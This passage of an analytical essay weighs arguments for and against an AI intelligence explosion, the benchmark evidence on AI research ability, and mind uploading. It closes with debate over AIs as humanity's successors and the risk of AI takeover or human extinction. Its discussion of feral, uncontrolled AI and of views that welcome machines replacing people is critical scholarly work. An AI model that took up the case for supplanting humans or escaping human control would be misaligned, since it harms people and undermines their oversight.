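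Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience time, and the workers are machines running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop the process well before infinity, as would any step that does not speed up when the designers think faster, such as pouring concrete for a chip factory.

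### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom expressed the argument as an equation, dI/dt = O/R, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. He argued that effort would increase for two reasons. First, more investors and researchers would join in as machines approached the human level. Second, after a later point he called the "crossover", the system would do most of the work of improving itself, so each gain in its intelligence would increase the effort going into further improvement.

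Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to stay low or fall. A machine that had just reached human level might improve quickly by reading the whole internet, or its owners might run it on far more computers. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take minutes to years, though he did not rule out decades.

A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, breaks this argument into ten steps and calls the fifth the most controversial. The fifth step is that a high ratio of effort to difficulty either produces explosive growth by itself or brings the crossover close. The guide uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, its own staff would benefit, since they use it too. But they might spend only half a per cent of their working time searching, so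 they would make their next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible gain. Improving a product speeds up its makers substantially only when the product does nearly all of their work.

A commenter on the guide also doubted the easy gains, arguing that developers would hardly wait until their machine reached human level to have it read the internet, since reading it would be one way to reach that level. This turned out to be right. Companies trained their language models on huge collections of text from the start, when the models could barely write a paragraph, so they were already using this source of gains before any model could do research.

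Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that Bostrom never gives a measurable definition of intelligence, so his equation has no units. Benthall also shows that growth depends heavily on how difficulty, the equation's denominator, changes with intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel, and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year.

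Benthall then treats intelligence as prediction and lists four ways to improve it. A system can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting assumptions just by thinking, since any sound reason to change them would come from evidence. It can also gather more data, which requires interacting with the outside world. He concludes that a system cannot improve explosively just by rewriting its own program. These limits exist, but he does not show that they lie near the human level. A machine that made nearly perfect use of existing data and hardware might already be far more capable than any person. The argument also covers a system working in isolation, whereas AI companies give their systems data, chips and experiments to run.

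### How fast each doubling follows the last

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, and suppose they do all the work of improving themselves. Then

dI/dt = cI^r

where c sets the initial pace and r measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r equals 1, it is exponential. If r is above 1, I would become infinite after a finite time.

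The time needed to double I is proportional to I^(1 − r), so each doubling takes q = 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply intelligence by 1,024, and the table shows how long they take in total if the first takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 times | 24 months |
| 1.32 | 0.8 times | 54 months |
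| 1 | the same | 120 months |
| 0.74 | 1.2 times | 312 months |
| 0 | 2 times | about 1,023 years |

At q = 0.8, all the doublings after the tenth, however many there were, would fit into about another six months. This is why a modest difference in r matters so much, and it also means that "no explosion" covers very different futures. At q = 1.2, growth keeps slowing down, but machines still become a thousand times more intelligent in 26 years. They could transform a society in that time, and people would have little time to prepare for it.

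Bostrom's equation fits this model. Constant recalcitrance gives r = 1, and Benthall's rising recalcitrance gives r = 0. In Bostrom's most dramatic example, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so r approaches 2 as the system takes over its own improvement. After the crossover, a system that had been doubling every 18 months would double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reach infinity at 18 months. Bostrom meant this as an illustration and noted that physical limits would interfere.

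The model treats intelligence as a single number with no upper limit. It also treats r as a constant, although r might be 1.3 for three doublings and 0.6 afterwards. It leaves out human researchers, money, chips, the months a training run takes however clever its designers are, and the possibility that someone decides to stop.

Whether r = 1 counts as an explosion depends partly on how people choose to measure intelligence, because exponential growth is steady on a logarithmic scale. When r is above 1, growth is explosive even on that scale, because the logarithm also goes to infinity in finite time.

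### Five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to matter. He points out how strong the opposing claim is. Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most believers have faster growth in mind. His first reason for doubt is that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence.

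Rapid growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The population grew faster and faster, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 4 billion in 1975, but people then began to have fewer children. In 2026 the population is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He also cites the eighteen-fold rise in research effort that kept Moore's law going. Thorstad thinks machines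 would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. The fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them creates heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

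The fifth reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than hardware improves. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements. He adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would say.

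Chalmers had supported proportionality by noting that a small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns stay high after many rounds. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. The criticism is fair, and it leaves the third premise with little direct support.

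Against Bostrom, he argues that several of the expected gains, such as more data or faster chips, are plausible but too small to make a machine superintelligent. Others, such as a single decisive insight into software, merely restate the hope for superintelligence. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance also assumed that Moore's law had held with roughly constant effort, but the effort had multiplied.

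### What the eighteen-fold figure can show

Several readers answered Thorstad in comments on Riley Harris's summary of his paper. One noted that in standard models of economic growth, growth keeps accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, if AI can replace people in most tasks and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive, only one reason to ask for better arguments.

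The reply about growth models is stronger than this answer implies, as the chip figures show. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling needed about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. Suppose the chips had done the research themselves. If doubling their capacity had doubled the research effort, each doubling would have taken about 0.57 times as long as the last, and progress would have been explosive. If it had raised the effort by only 10 per cent, each doubling would have taken about 1.05 times as long, and progress would have slowed. Progress would have sped up only if the effort had risen by more than about 15 per cent with each doubling. So to tell whether growth would speed up, we need to know how much research a better machine can do as well as how hard ideas are to find.

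The same figures weaken one of Thorstad's points against Bostrom. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, not for one more doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about two million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, its recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad has good grounds for denying that it is proportional, but his case then rests on the weak returns to hardware, and the eighteen-fold increase in effort adds much less than it seems to.

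Other commenters on Harris's summary disputed the argument from bottlenecks. They argued that clever researchers find ways round obstacles. If they run short of data, for example, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. One commenter asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. Those games are a favourable case, because a program can quickly play millions of them against itself. Bottlenecks are harder to get round when a test requires a patient, a harvest or a month on a large cluster of computers.

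Yudkowsky had framed the subject similarly in a 2013 technical report on the returns to what he calls "cognitive reinvestment", and listed it as an open problem. For a long time nobody could do much to solve it, because no machine could do enough AI research to measure.

### Machines that choose experiments

The most relevant measurement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests one part of a researcher's job: deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. This skill, which the paper calls experimental taste, matters a great deal to the dispute because it determines how much progress a laboratory gets from its computers.

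They wrote eight new tasks typical of AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments in words, and a second AI system wrote and ran the code. Every participant used the same coding system, so that programming skill would not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI research. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding system, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

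The score is a ratio of computing time. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

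Another result in the same paper weighs against reading this acceleration as the start of an explosion. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration, and the measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This is probably because, near the expert's level, a slightly better result takes much more computing, so a small gain in quality counts as a large saving of time. The same models over the same months therefore show an accelerating trend on one scale and a steady one on another, a difficulty Chalmers had noticed in theory.

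The models' ideas were also modest. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the submissions by how far they went beyond published work. Most tuned an existing method or combined several. None contained a structural component new to the literature, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. The human experts' submissions contained none as well, so the result is weak evidence that machines cannot yet produce the ideas that long-term progress needs. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the tasks may not reward invention.

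The paper's tasks come with a quick and reliable score, which makes them easier than real research in one important way. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models also had weaknesses as researchers. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

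Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecast of AI progress. The model's probability that better research taste alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste improves as fast in leading companies' large projects as it does on one chip. The figures are useful mainly for showing how much a forecast can depend on one quantity that people have only just begun to measure.

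Above all, the three-month doubling is not an estimate of r, because companies were spending more money, hiring more people and buying more chips during the same months that their models took on more of the research. Estimating r would require separating the progress that came from better models from the progress that came from the extra spending.

### From proofs to laboratories

Mathematics gives better evidence that machines can have new ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Earlier that month, a startup's research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of its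 run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

Specialists had worked on these problems for years, so the successes cannot come from repeating the literature. They also count against the simplest form of the fishing argument. A different kind of searcher found proofs that people had failed to find for decades, so the difficulty of the remaining problems depends partly on who is searching. Thorstad can still reply that a new kind of searcher should be expected to make a burst of discoveries, and that it too will eventually run out of problems it finds easy.

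However, a computer can check a mathematical proof, and few other sciences have anything similar. The VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that verifies each step. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 per cent that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

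Other reports describe the same shift. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest new question for science funders, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that experimental validation remains expensive and slow. These findings support Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. They also make some forecasts look too fast, such as Amodei's estimate that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10, reported in MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). Generating ideas faster shortens the search for a drug, but doctors must still spend years observing the drug's effects.

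AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments are programs, which can run day and night without patients or laboratories, but they need chips and time. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year. A researcher with better judgment about which experiments to run also needs fewer of them, so the waiting time can shrink too.

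### Electricity and chips

Physical limits are harder to dispute, and so far they operate over years. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The International Energy Agency expects that figure to double by 2030, with AI causing about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency says that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are slowing growth, and that developers will not build everything they have planned.

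Computing power will grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computation per unit of energy, but nobody can double the world's stock of chips in a month. It is therefore very implausible that machines will multiply their own hardware within days in the next few years. A superintelligence might eventually build factories faster than people do, but this could speed up chip production only after the superintelligence existed and its first factories were finished.

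The remaining possibility is an explosion in software alone, in which machines find better algorithms and training methods while the number of chips stays about the same. Jaffe and Sherburn cite work by Davidson and Eth on this possibility. A shortage of chips does not by itself rule this out, because experimental taste multiplies what researchers can do with the chips they already have. A laboratory whose systems choose experiments twice as well can do the same work in half the time.

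More thinking may also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model think longer between runs, it used its experimental computing 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53 per cent more total cost, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no gain at all. Their budget counted the chips that ran experiments but not the chips on which the model did its thinking, so the test cannot establish whether longer thinking saves computing overall or only shifts it from experiments to thinking. The difference matters when chips are scarce, because a company has to use the same supply for both.

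### Failed predictions and a missing measurement

Sceptics who thought machines would not reach expert level at research for a very long time, if ever, have fared worst. Thorstad lists several of them but wisely does not rely on their arguments. Even Chalmers, who took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Halfway through that period, machines choose experiments better than the best of a group of experts and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, though they still cannot do everything an average person can.

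Jaffe and Sherburn's results also meet one of Thorstad's own challenges, which was for believers to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. He had said that nobody had offered a plausible one. On their tasks, the leading models' multiplier has risen about 85-fold since GPT-4 in 2023, and even the slower-growing measure of final quality fits an exponential trend. The field is narrow, though, and the trend covers only three years. It also doesn't show that performance keeps pace with computing power, which developers have increased exponentially too, so Thorstad could still be right that returns to hardware are weak.

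The believers' predictions have been no better. Good's machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. In 1996 the young Yudkowsky predicted a singularity for 2021, a prediction he later disowned, and that did not arrive either. Bostrom thought it possible for a machine to pass from human level to superintelligence within days. On the tasks in *TasteVal*, successive models caught up with the experts and then passed them over a period of months, with no sudden leap. This is only weak evidence against such a fast transition, because people were still doing much of the work of improving the models, and Bostrom's argument concerns what happens once the machine does most of that work itself.

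Nobody has yet tested the central point of dispute, which is whether each doubling of machines' ability will take less time than the last, or more, once machines do nearly all AI research. A direct test would hold the number of chips and human researchers fixed, let each generation of models develop the next, and time the doublings on several measures. Only the companies that build the models could run it at full scale, and they would have to give up some growth to keep the inputs fixed. A result with q well below 1 would also be a reason to stop early.

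## Whether digital minds could carry on human lives and values

If machines come to design better machines, human brains will not speed up along with them. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people who want to match such machines will probably have to give up their biological brains. Some transhumanists hope to move into computers themselves. Others would be content if digital beings carried on what people value. Both hopes depend on a chain of claims:

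1. A mind is a pattern of information processing. What matters is how its parts affect one another, not what they consist of.
2. A computer can run the same pattern.
3. A being with that pattern would be conscious, as the original was.
4. A person survives wherever their pattern continues.
5. Digital beings could therefore be us. Even those that copied nobody in particular could be our heirs.

The claim that a person could survive as a digital copy depends on four assumptions, each of which could fail separately. Neurons might do something that no computer program can reproduce. Even if a perfect copy is possible in principle, engineers may never build a good enough scanner. A copy might behave exactly like the original but feel nothing. Even if it felt everything the original felt, it might be a different person, as an identical twin is. Olson illustrates this last possibility in *The Central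 Dogma Of Transhumanism* with gods, who might exist even if no human being could become one. Digital heirs would not have to be the same people as their predecessors, because children can carry on their parents' values without being their parents. But they would have to be conscious to enjoy anything.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

To argue that an upload would be conscious, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with tiny devices. Each device sends exactly the signals its neuron would have sent, so the person talks and acts as before. Their consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade, or remain. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron or a part of one would make the difference between a rich inner life and none. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white but sincerely describe a red sunset. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious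 being could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness would remain throughout, and that it depends on how a system is organised and not on its material.

Chalmers's argument is a good one against the idea that silicon itself rules out experience. But nobody could confirm its conclusion by asking the person, because the devices would produce the same words whether or not the person was conscious, and Chalmers grants that there is no "consciousness meter". He also assumes that a device could do everything relevant that a neuron does.

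The argument applies to copied brains and gives little support to claims about AI systems built in other ways. A language model can describe the smell of rain because it learned from people who have smelled it, but its internal organisation may be very different from theirs. It might be conscious for some other reason, but anyone who regards such systems as humanity's heirs would have to give that reason.

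### One brain and two computers

Suppose a machine scans Anna's brain, destroying it in the process, and a technician runs the resulting program on a computer in Oslo. Somebody wakes up there with Anna's memories, jokes and plans. If having the same mental pattern makes someone the same person, this is Anna. Suppose the technician also runs the program on a computer in Lima. The person in Lima has just as good a claim to be Anna, but they cannot both be her, because then they would be one person, and one of them can be asleep while the other is awake. Since neither has the better claim, it seems neither is Anna. But the computer in Oslo would have done exactly the same thing if the one in Lima had stayed off, so whether the person in Oslo is Anna would seem to depend on what happens in Lima.

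One possible answer is that a person literally is a pattern. Olson quotes Kurzweil, who suggests that he himself is a pattern that persists while its matter changes, like the one water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Two copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book, and the people in Oslo and Lima could be the same Anna in that sense. Olson replies that such a pattern cannot do anything. The sequence of words in *Moby-Dick* never falls asleep or changes its mind, as Anna does. She may have a pattern, but that does not explain how she could get to Oslo.

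A more common solution adds the condition that Anna survives as a later person with her psychology only if there is just one such person. This avoids the contradiction, but it has a consequence that is hard to accept. If a scanner copied Anna's brain without harming it, she would cease to exist as soon as somebody ran the copy, because two people would then continue her psychology. This would happen even if she were copied in secret. Defenders can add that her living body takes priority over the copy, but then they must explain why the body matters here when it does not matter in ordinary uploading.

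Derek Parfit accepted the condition but drew a different lesson from it. As Weir (2024) explains in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Parfit reasoned that if waking up in Oslo alone would be as good for Anna as ordinary survival, a second copy waking up in Lima cannot make the outcome as bad as death. Yet with two copies, nobody afterwards is Anna. Parfit concluded that it matters whether somebody will remember her life and carry out her plans, as both copies will, not whether that person is identical to her.

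Parfit's answer deals well with duplication, but Weir thinks it is fatal to transhumanism as its supporters usually present it. They want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is addressed to the reader from "Your Possible Future Self". According to Parfit, this kind of concern makes sense only if a self is something deep and all-or-nothing, such as a soul. But transhumanists argue that uploading is possible because a self is only a continuity of memory and character. Their case for wanting posthuman life therefore depends on a view of the self that their case for uploading rejects.

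The philosopher Ernest Sosa offers a reply that might rescue them. Someone who loves cubes, and then learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces, should start loving such solids rather than stop loving cubes. Likewise, people who learn that survival is only psychological continuity should start valuing that continuity. Weir responds that someone who values amethyst because it is supposed to prevent drunkenness has good reason to value it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

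Which comparison fits depends on why people want to survive. If Anna wants to finish her novel and see her daughter grow up, continuity gives her most of what she wants. If she wants to be there in some deeper sense, learning that no such sense exists would be a loss, but it would be the same loss for everyone who hopes to be alive next week. Weir has a stronger point about radical change. Parfit thought that continuity is worth less as it weakens, so people who rely on it have reason to prefer enhancements that leave their memories and character mostly intact. This makes becoming a superintelligence harder to justify than living to 150.

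### Slow replacement and the living body

Chalmers thinks the safest way to upload a mind is gradually. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Anna's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. If she survives the first replacement and the later ones are like it, she should survive them all. Her stream of consciousness would also continue throughout, which Chalmers considers very strong evidence that she would remain the same person. He is "reasonably confident" that people could survive this, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy and scan his brain all at once.

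Weir objects that he could probably survive if a Lego brick replaced 1 per cent of his brain, but not if Lego replaced all of it. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would do the work of neurons, but that difference helps Chalmers only if doing the same work preserves the person, which is what he set out to prove. Weir also argues, following the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, that there could be some conscious experience at every moment even if a new person had replaced the old one along the way.

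Slow replacement only postpones the problem of duplication. Once the last neuron has been replaced, Anna is a running program, and a technician could copy that program to Lima. Chalmers's supporters could say that the process that never stopped is Anna and the copy is somebody new. This is plausible, but they would have to give up the claim that a person survives wherever their pattern continues.

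Olson rejects uploading of every kind because he thinks people are organisms. On his view, Anna is an animal that was once an embryo, and no computer ever was, so no computer could be her. An organism can replace its matter bit by bit, but nobody can send one as a message. He would therefore say that neither the person in Oslo nor the one in Lima is Anna, and that adding or removing a copy would not change this.

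To test whether a copy could at least preserve what people care about in survival, Olson imagines that kidnappers scan his brain without harming it and let him choose whether they torture him or the copy. If he were completely selfish, he would have them torture the copy, so he doubts that uploading would do so. The case is persuasive while the original body is still there, but less so for Anna, whose body is gone, and Olson admits that he may be wrong about his own interests. Brain transplants are also awkward for his view, because if surgeons moved Anna's brain into another body, most people would say that she had gone with it, although most of the organism had stayed behind.

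Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive being replaced by a duplicate. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies. Some people already face a related choice. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) notes that Sam Altman signed up with a startup, Nectome, to have his brain preserved for uploading. A healthy person would risk far more in such a doubtful procedure than someone who is about to die.

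### What life extension preserves

The last of the seven contradictions Hughes found in transhumanism concerns the self. In *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, Hughes (2013) traces it to a disagreement between John Locke and David Hume. Locke thought memory makes someone the same person over time, and that this is why we can fairly punish people for what they did years ago. Hume looked for a lasting self and found only "a bundle or collection of different perceptions". Hughes believes neuroscience supports Hume. For example, when surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the halves can pursue conflicting goals. If there is no lasting self, it is unclear whose life transhumanists hope to extend.

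Max More argues that people survive great changes, even the loss of their memories, as long as the result fulfils the values they had before. Hughes (2011), in *Contradictions of the Enlightenment*, replies that posthumans are as likely to change their inherited values as their bodies. Schneider has asked whether people who plan a radical enhancement are only providing for whoever will most resemble them. Hughes answers that everyone does this all the time, since anyone who saves for a pension is providing for a later person who will be somewhat like them.

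Hughes learned from Buddhism that people can live meaningful and even joyful lives without believing in a lasting self. In the subtitle of *The Illusiveness of Immortality* (2004), he predicted that the longer people live, the more they will realise that no self is living their lives. The political implications trouble him more, because liberal democracy assumes lasting individuals who have rights and answer for their actions. He suggests the law should keep the fiction of a lasting self for some purposes and drop it for others, depending on what would be best for future people as a whole. He compares this with holding criminals responsible even if neuroscience shows that nobody truly chooses to commit crimes. He admits he cannot say what laws would look like without the fiction, or what "liberty, equality and fraternity" would mean.

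His answer leaves most of the case for medical research on ageing intact, since pain and dementia are bad for whoever has them. It gives less reason to want one person to live for 960 years rather than twelve people to live for 80 years each. If Anna's connection with her distant future self is weak, she has less reason to favour that person over everyone else who will be alive then.

But the contradiction is less complete than Hughes suggests. Evidence against an inner owner of experiences does not cast doubt on the existence of a living organism. If Olson is right, a treatment that kept Anna's body healthy for 300 years would extend the life of the same being, whatever neuroscientists discovered about her sense of self. Hughes's contradiction is therefore a bigger problem for uploading and radical changes of mind than for longer biological lives.

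### AIs as descendants

People who doubt that they could survive in a computer may still hope for digital heirs. The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, defends this hope in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He uses "genes" for anything that codes for the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. He argues that developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a love of liberty, and that AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build. Hanson concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants". Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange those descendants are, so he considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight AIs.

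Hanson compares people who would stop AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber or even kill those who stayed behind. He argues that before there are any settlers, there is no rival group to fear, only different kinds of possible descendants.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he means the word literally when he calls AIs our descendants. He uses the definition from the general theory of natural selection, in which a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes. By this standard, a kicked pebble that knocks others in the same direction has descendants, though not very valuable ones. One reader objected that this definition gives nobody a reason to care about AIs. People love their children because of instinct and tradition, the reader argued, and will not come to love machines just because Hanson uses the same word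 for both.

The objection is sound. Even if natural selection favours something, Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" means it does not follow that people ought to favour it too. People don't follow natural selection in their own families either. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people care about children, love and friendship but hardly at all about spreading their DNA, and that they began having sex without reproducing when technology allowed it.

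Hanson could argue, without appealing to evolution, that any being that shares our laughter and love of liberty deserves our goodwill. That would be a better argument, but it requires evidence that AIs have these traits rather than just imitate them. Parents can also be glad that their children will outlive them without agreeing to be killed by them. In 2023, Hanson thought AIs were at least decades from replacing people in most jobs, and further still from being able to kill everyone. Now that models can choose AI experiments better than experts, his timetable is less reassuring. Once such machines exist, they will also share the world with living people, and could be their rivals as well as their descendants.

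### Musk's remark and Torres's charge

In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people thought Musk wanted machines to replace humans. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

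Musk's statements in interviews were more mixed. Later in October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to control machines a million times more intelligent than they are. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he thought such machines might treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without ruling them. In December he told Tablet magazine that humans might be only a bootloader. But Huxiu also reported him saying that he was on humanity's side and hoped a superintelligence would protect people.

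Musk therefore predicts that people will lose control but hopes they will live safely alongside the machines. Neither the prediction nor the hope amounts to welcoming humanity's replacement. His October post comes closer to welcoming it, because he counts the spread of superintelligence as a success without mentioning whether any humans remain.

Torres cites the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out humanity. In 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Torres defended transhumanism in 2009 under the name Verdoux, but now accuses much of Silicon Valley of accepting human extinction, whether people upload themselves or build separate AIs to take over.

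The charge is fair against anyone who wants machines instead of people. Whether it is fair against those who hope to upload themselves depends on whether Anna would survive in Oslo. If she would, the human species could end without anybody dying. If Olson is right that she would not, universal uploading would kill everyone, even if they all volunteered, and leave behind copies who were sure they had survived. Torres also thinks uploading would kill people, arguing that a mind can be copied but a self cannot, since otherwise a person with two copies could be both alive and dead.

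Torres also extends the charge to Scott Alexander, who wrote that banning AI smarter than humans for ever would condemn civilisation to permanent childhood or an early grave. Extending it to him goes too far, because Alexander wants scientists to have time to make AI safe before anyone builds it, and someone can oppose a permanent ban while wanting humans to continue. Torres's complaint about consent is stronger, since very few people have asked for AI to run the world, and those who would give it control have paid little attention to how everyone else might react.

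### Kirsch and Ćirković

The poet and critic Adam Kirsch argues in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) that transhumanists and the most radical environmentalists both seek "a world without us". The environmentalists want people to disappear for the sake of nature, while the transhumanists want them to give way to better minds. He warns that the two groups, though they seem to have nothing in common, might join forces.

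Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade who sympathises with transhumanism, calls this a false symmetry in *The penalty of Adams*. He says that most transhumanists consider human extinction neither necessary nor desirable. Extinction also rules out any later choice, whereas a world with posthumans could still contain humans. Above all, he argues that new forms of life do not have to displace old ones. When cells with nuclei evolved, the simpler prokaryotes (bacteria and similar organisms) survived and gained new places to live. Lizards also survived the spread of mammals, and birds flourished.

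This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that creating posthumans must mean the end of humans. But Ćirković also dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense", which his examples cannot justify. He chose groups that we know survived, and each contains many species, while humanity is a single species. Birds as a group survived the arrival of humans, but the moas, large flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of people settling there.

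Coexistence is also easier when two kinds of creature need different things. Many bacteria, for example, live inside animals and benefit from them. But machines and people would both want electricity, metals and land, at least until the machines could get what they needed elsewhere. A lizard can survive near cats because cats make mistakes, but a machine that could foresee how people would respond might make far fewer. *The Selfish Machine* cites the "gorilla problem": gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on us. A species can also survive in conditions its members would never have chosen, as the chimpanzees in Musk's comparison do.

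However, natural selection may be the wrong model for AI. *The Selfish Machine* argues that intelligent planning guides the selection of AIs, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones, much as breeders have made dogs tamer than wolves. It accepts that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing as wild animals do. Whether people could live alongside them would then depend mainly on the machines' goals and who controlled their copying. Yudkowsky and others who warn of extinction usually argue from the goals such machines might have, and Ćirković's examples do not address that argument.

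### A future without experience

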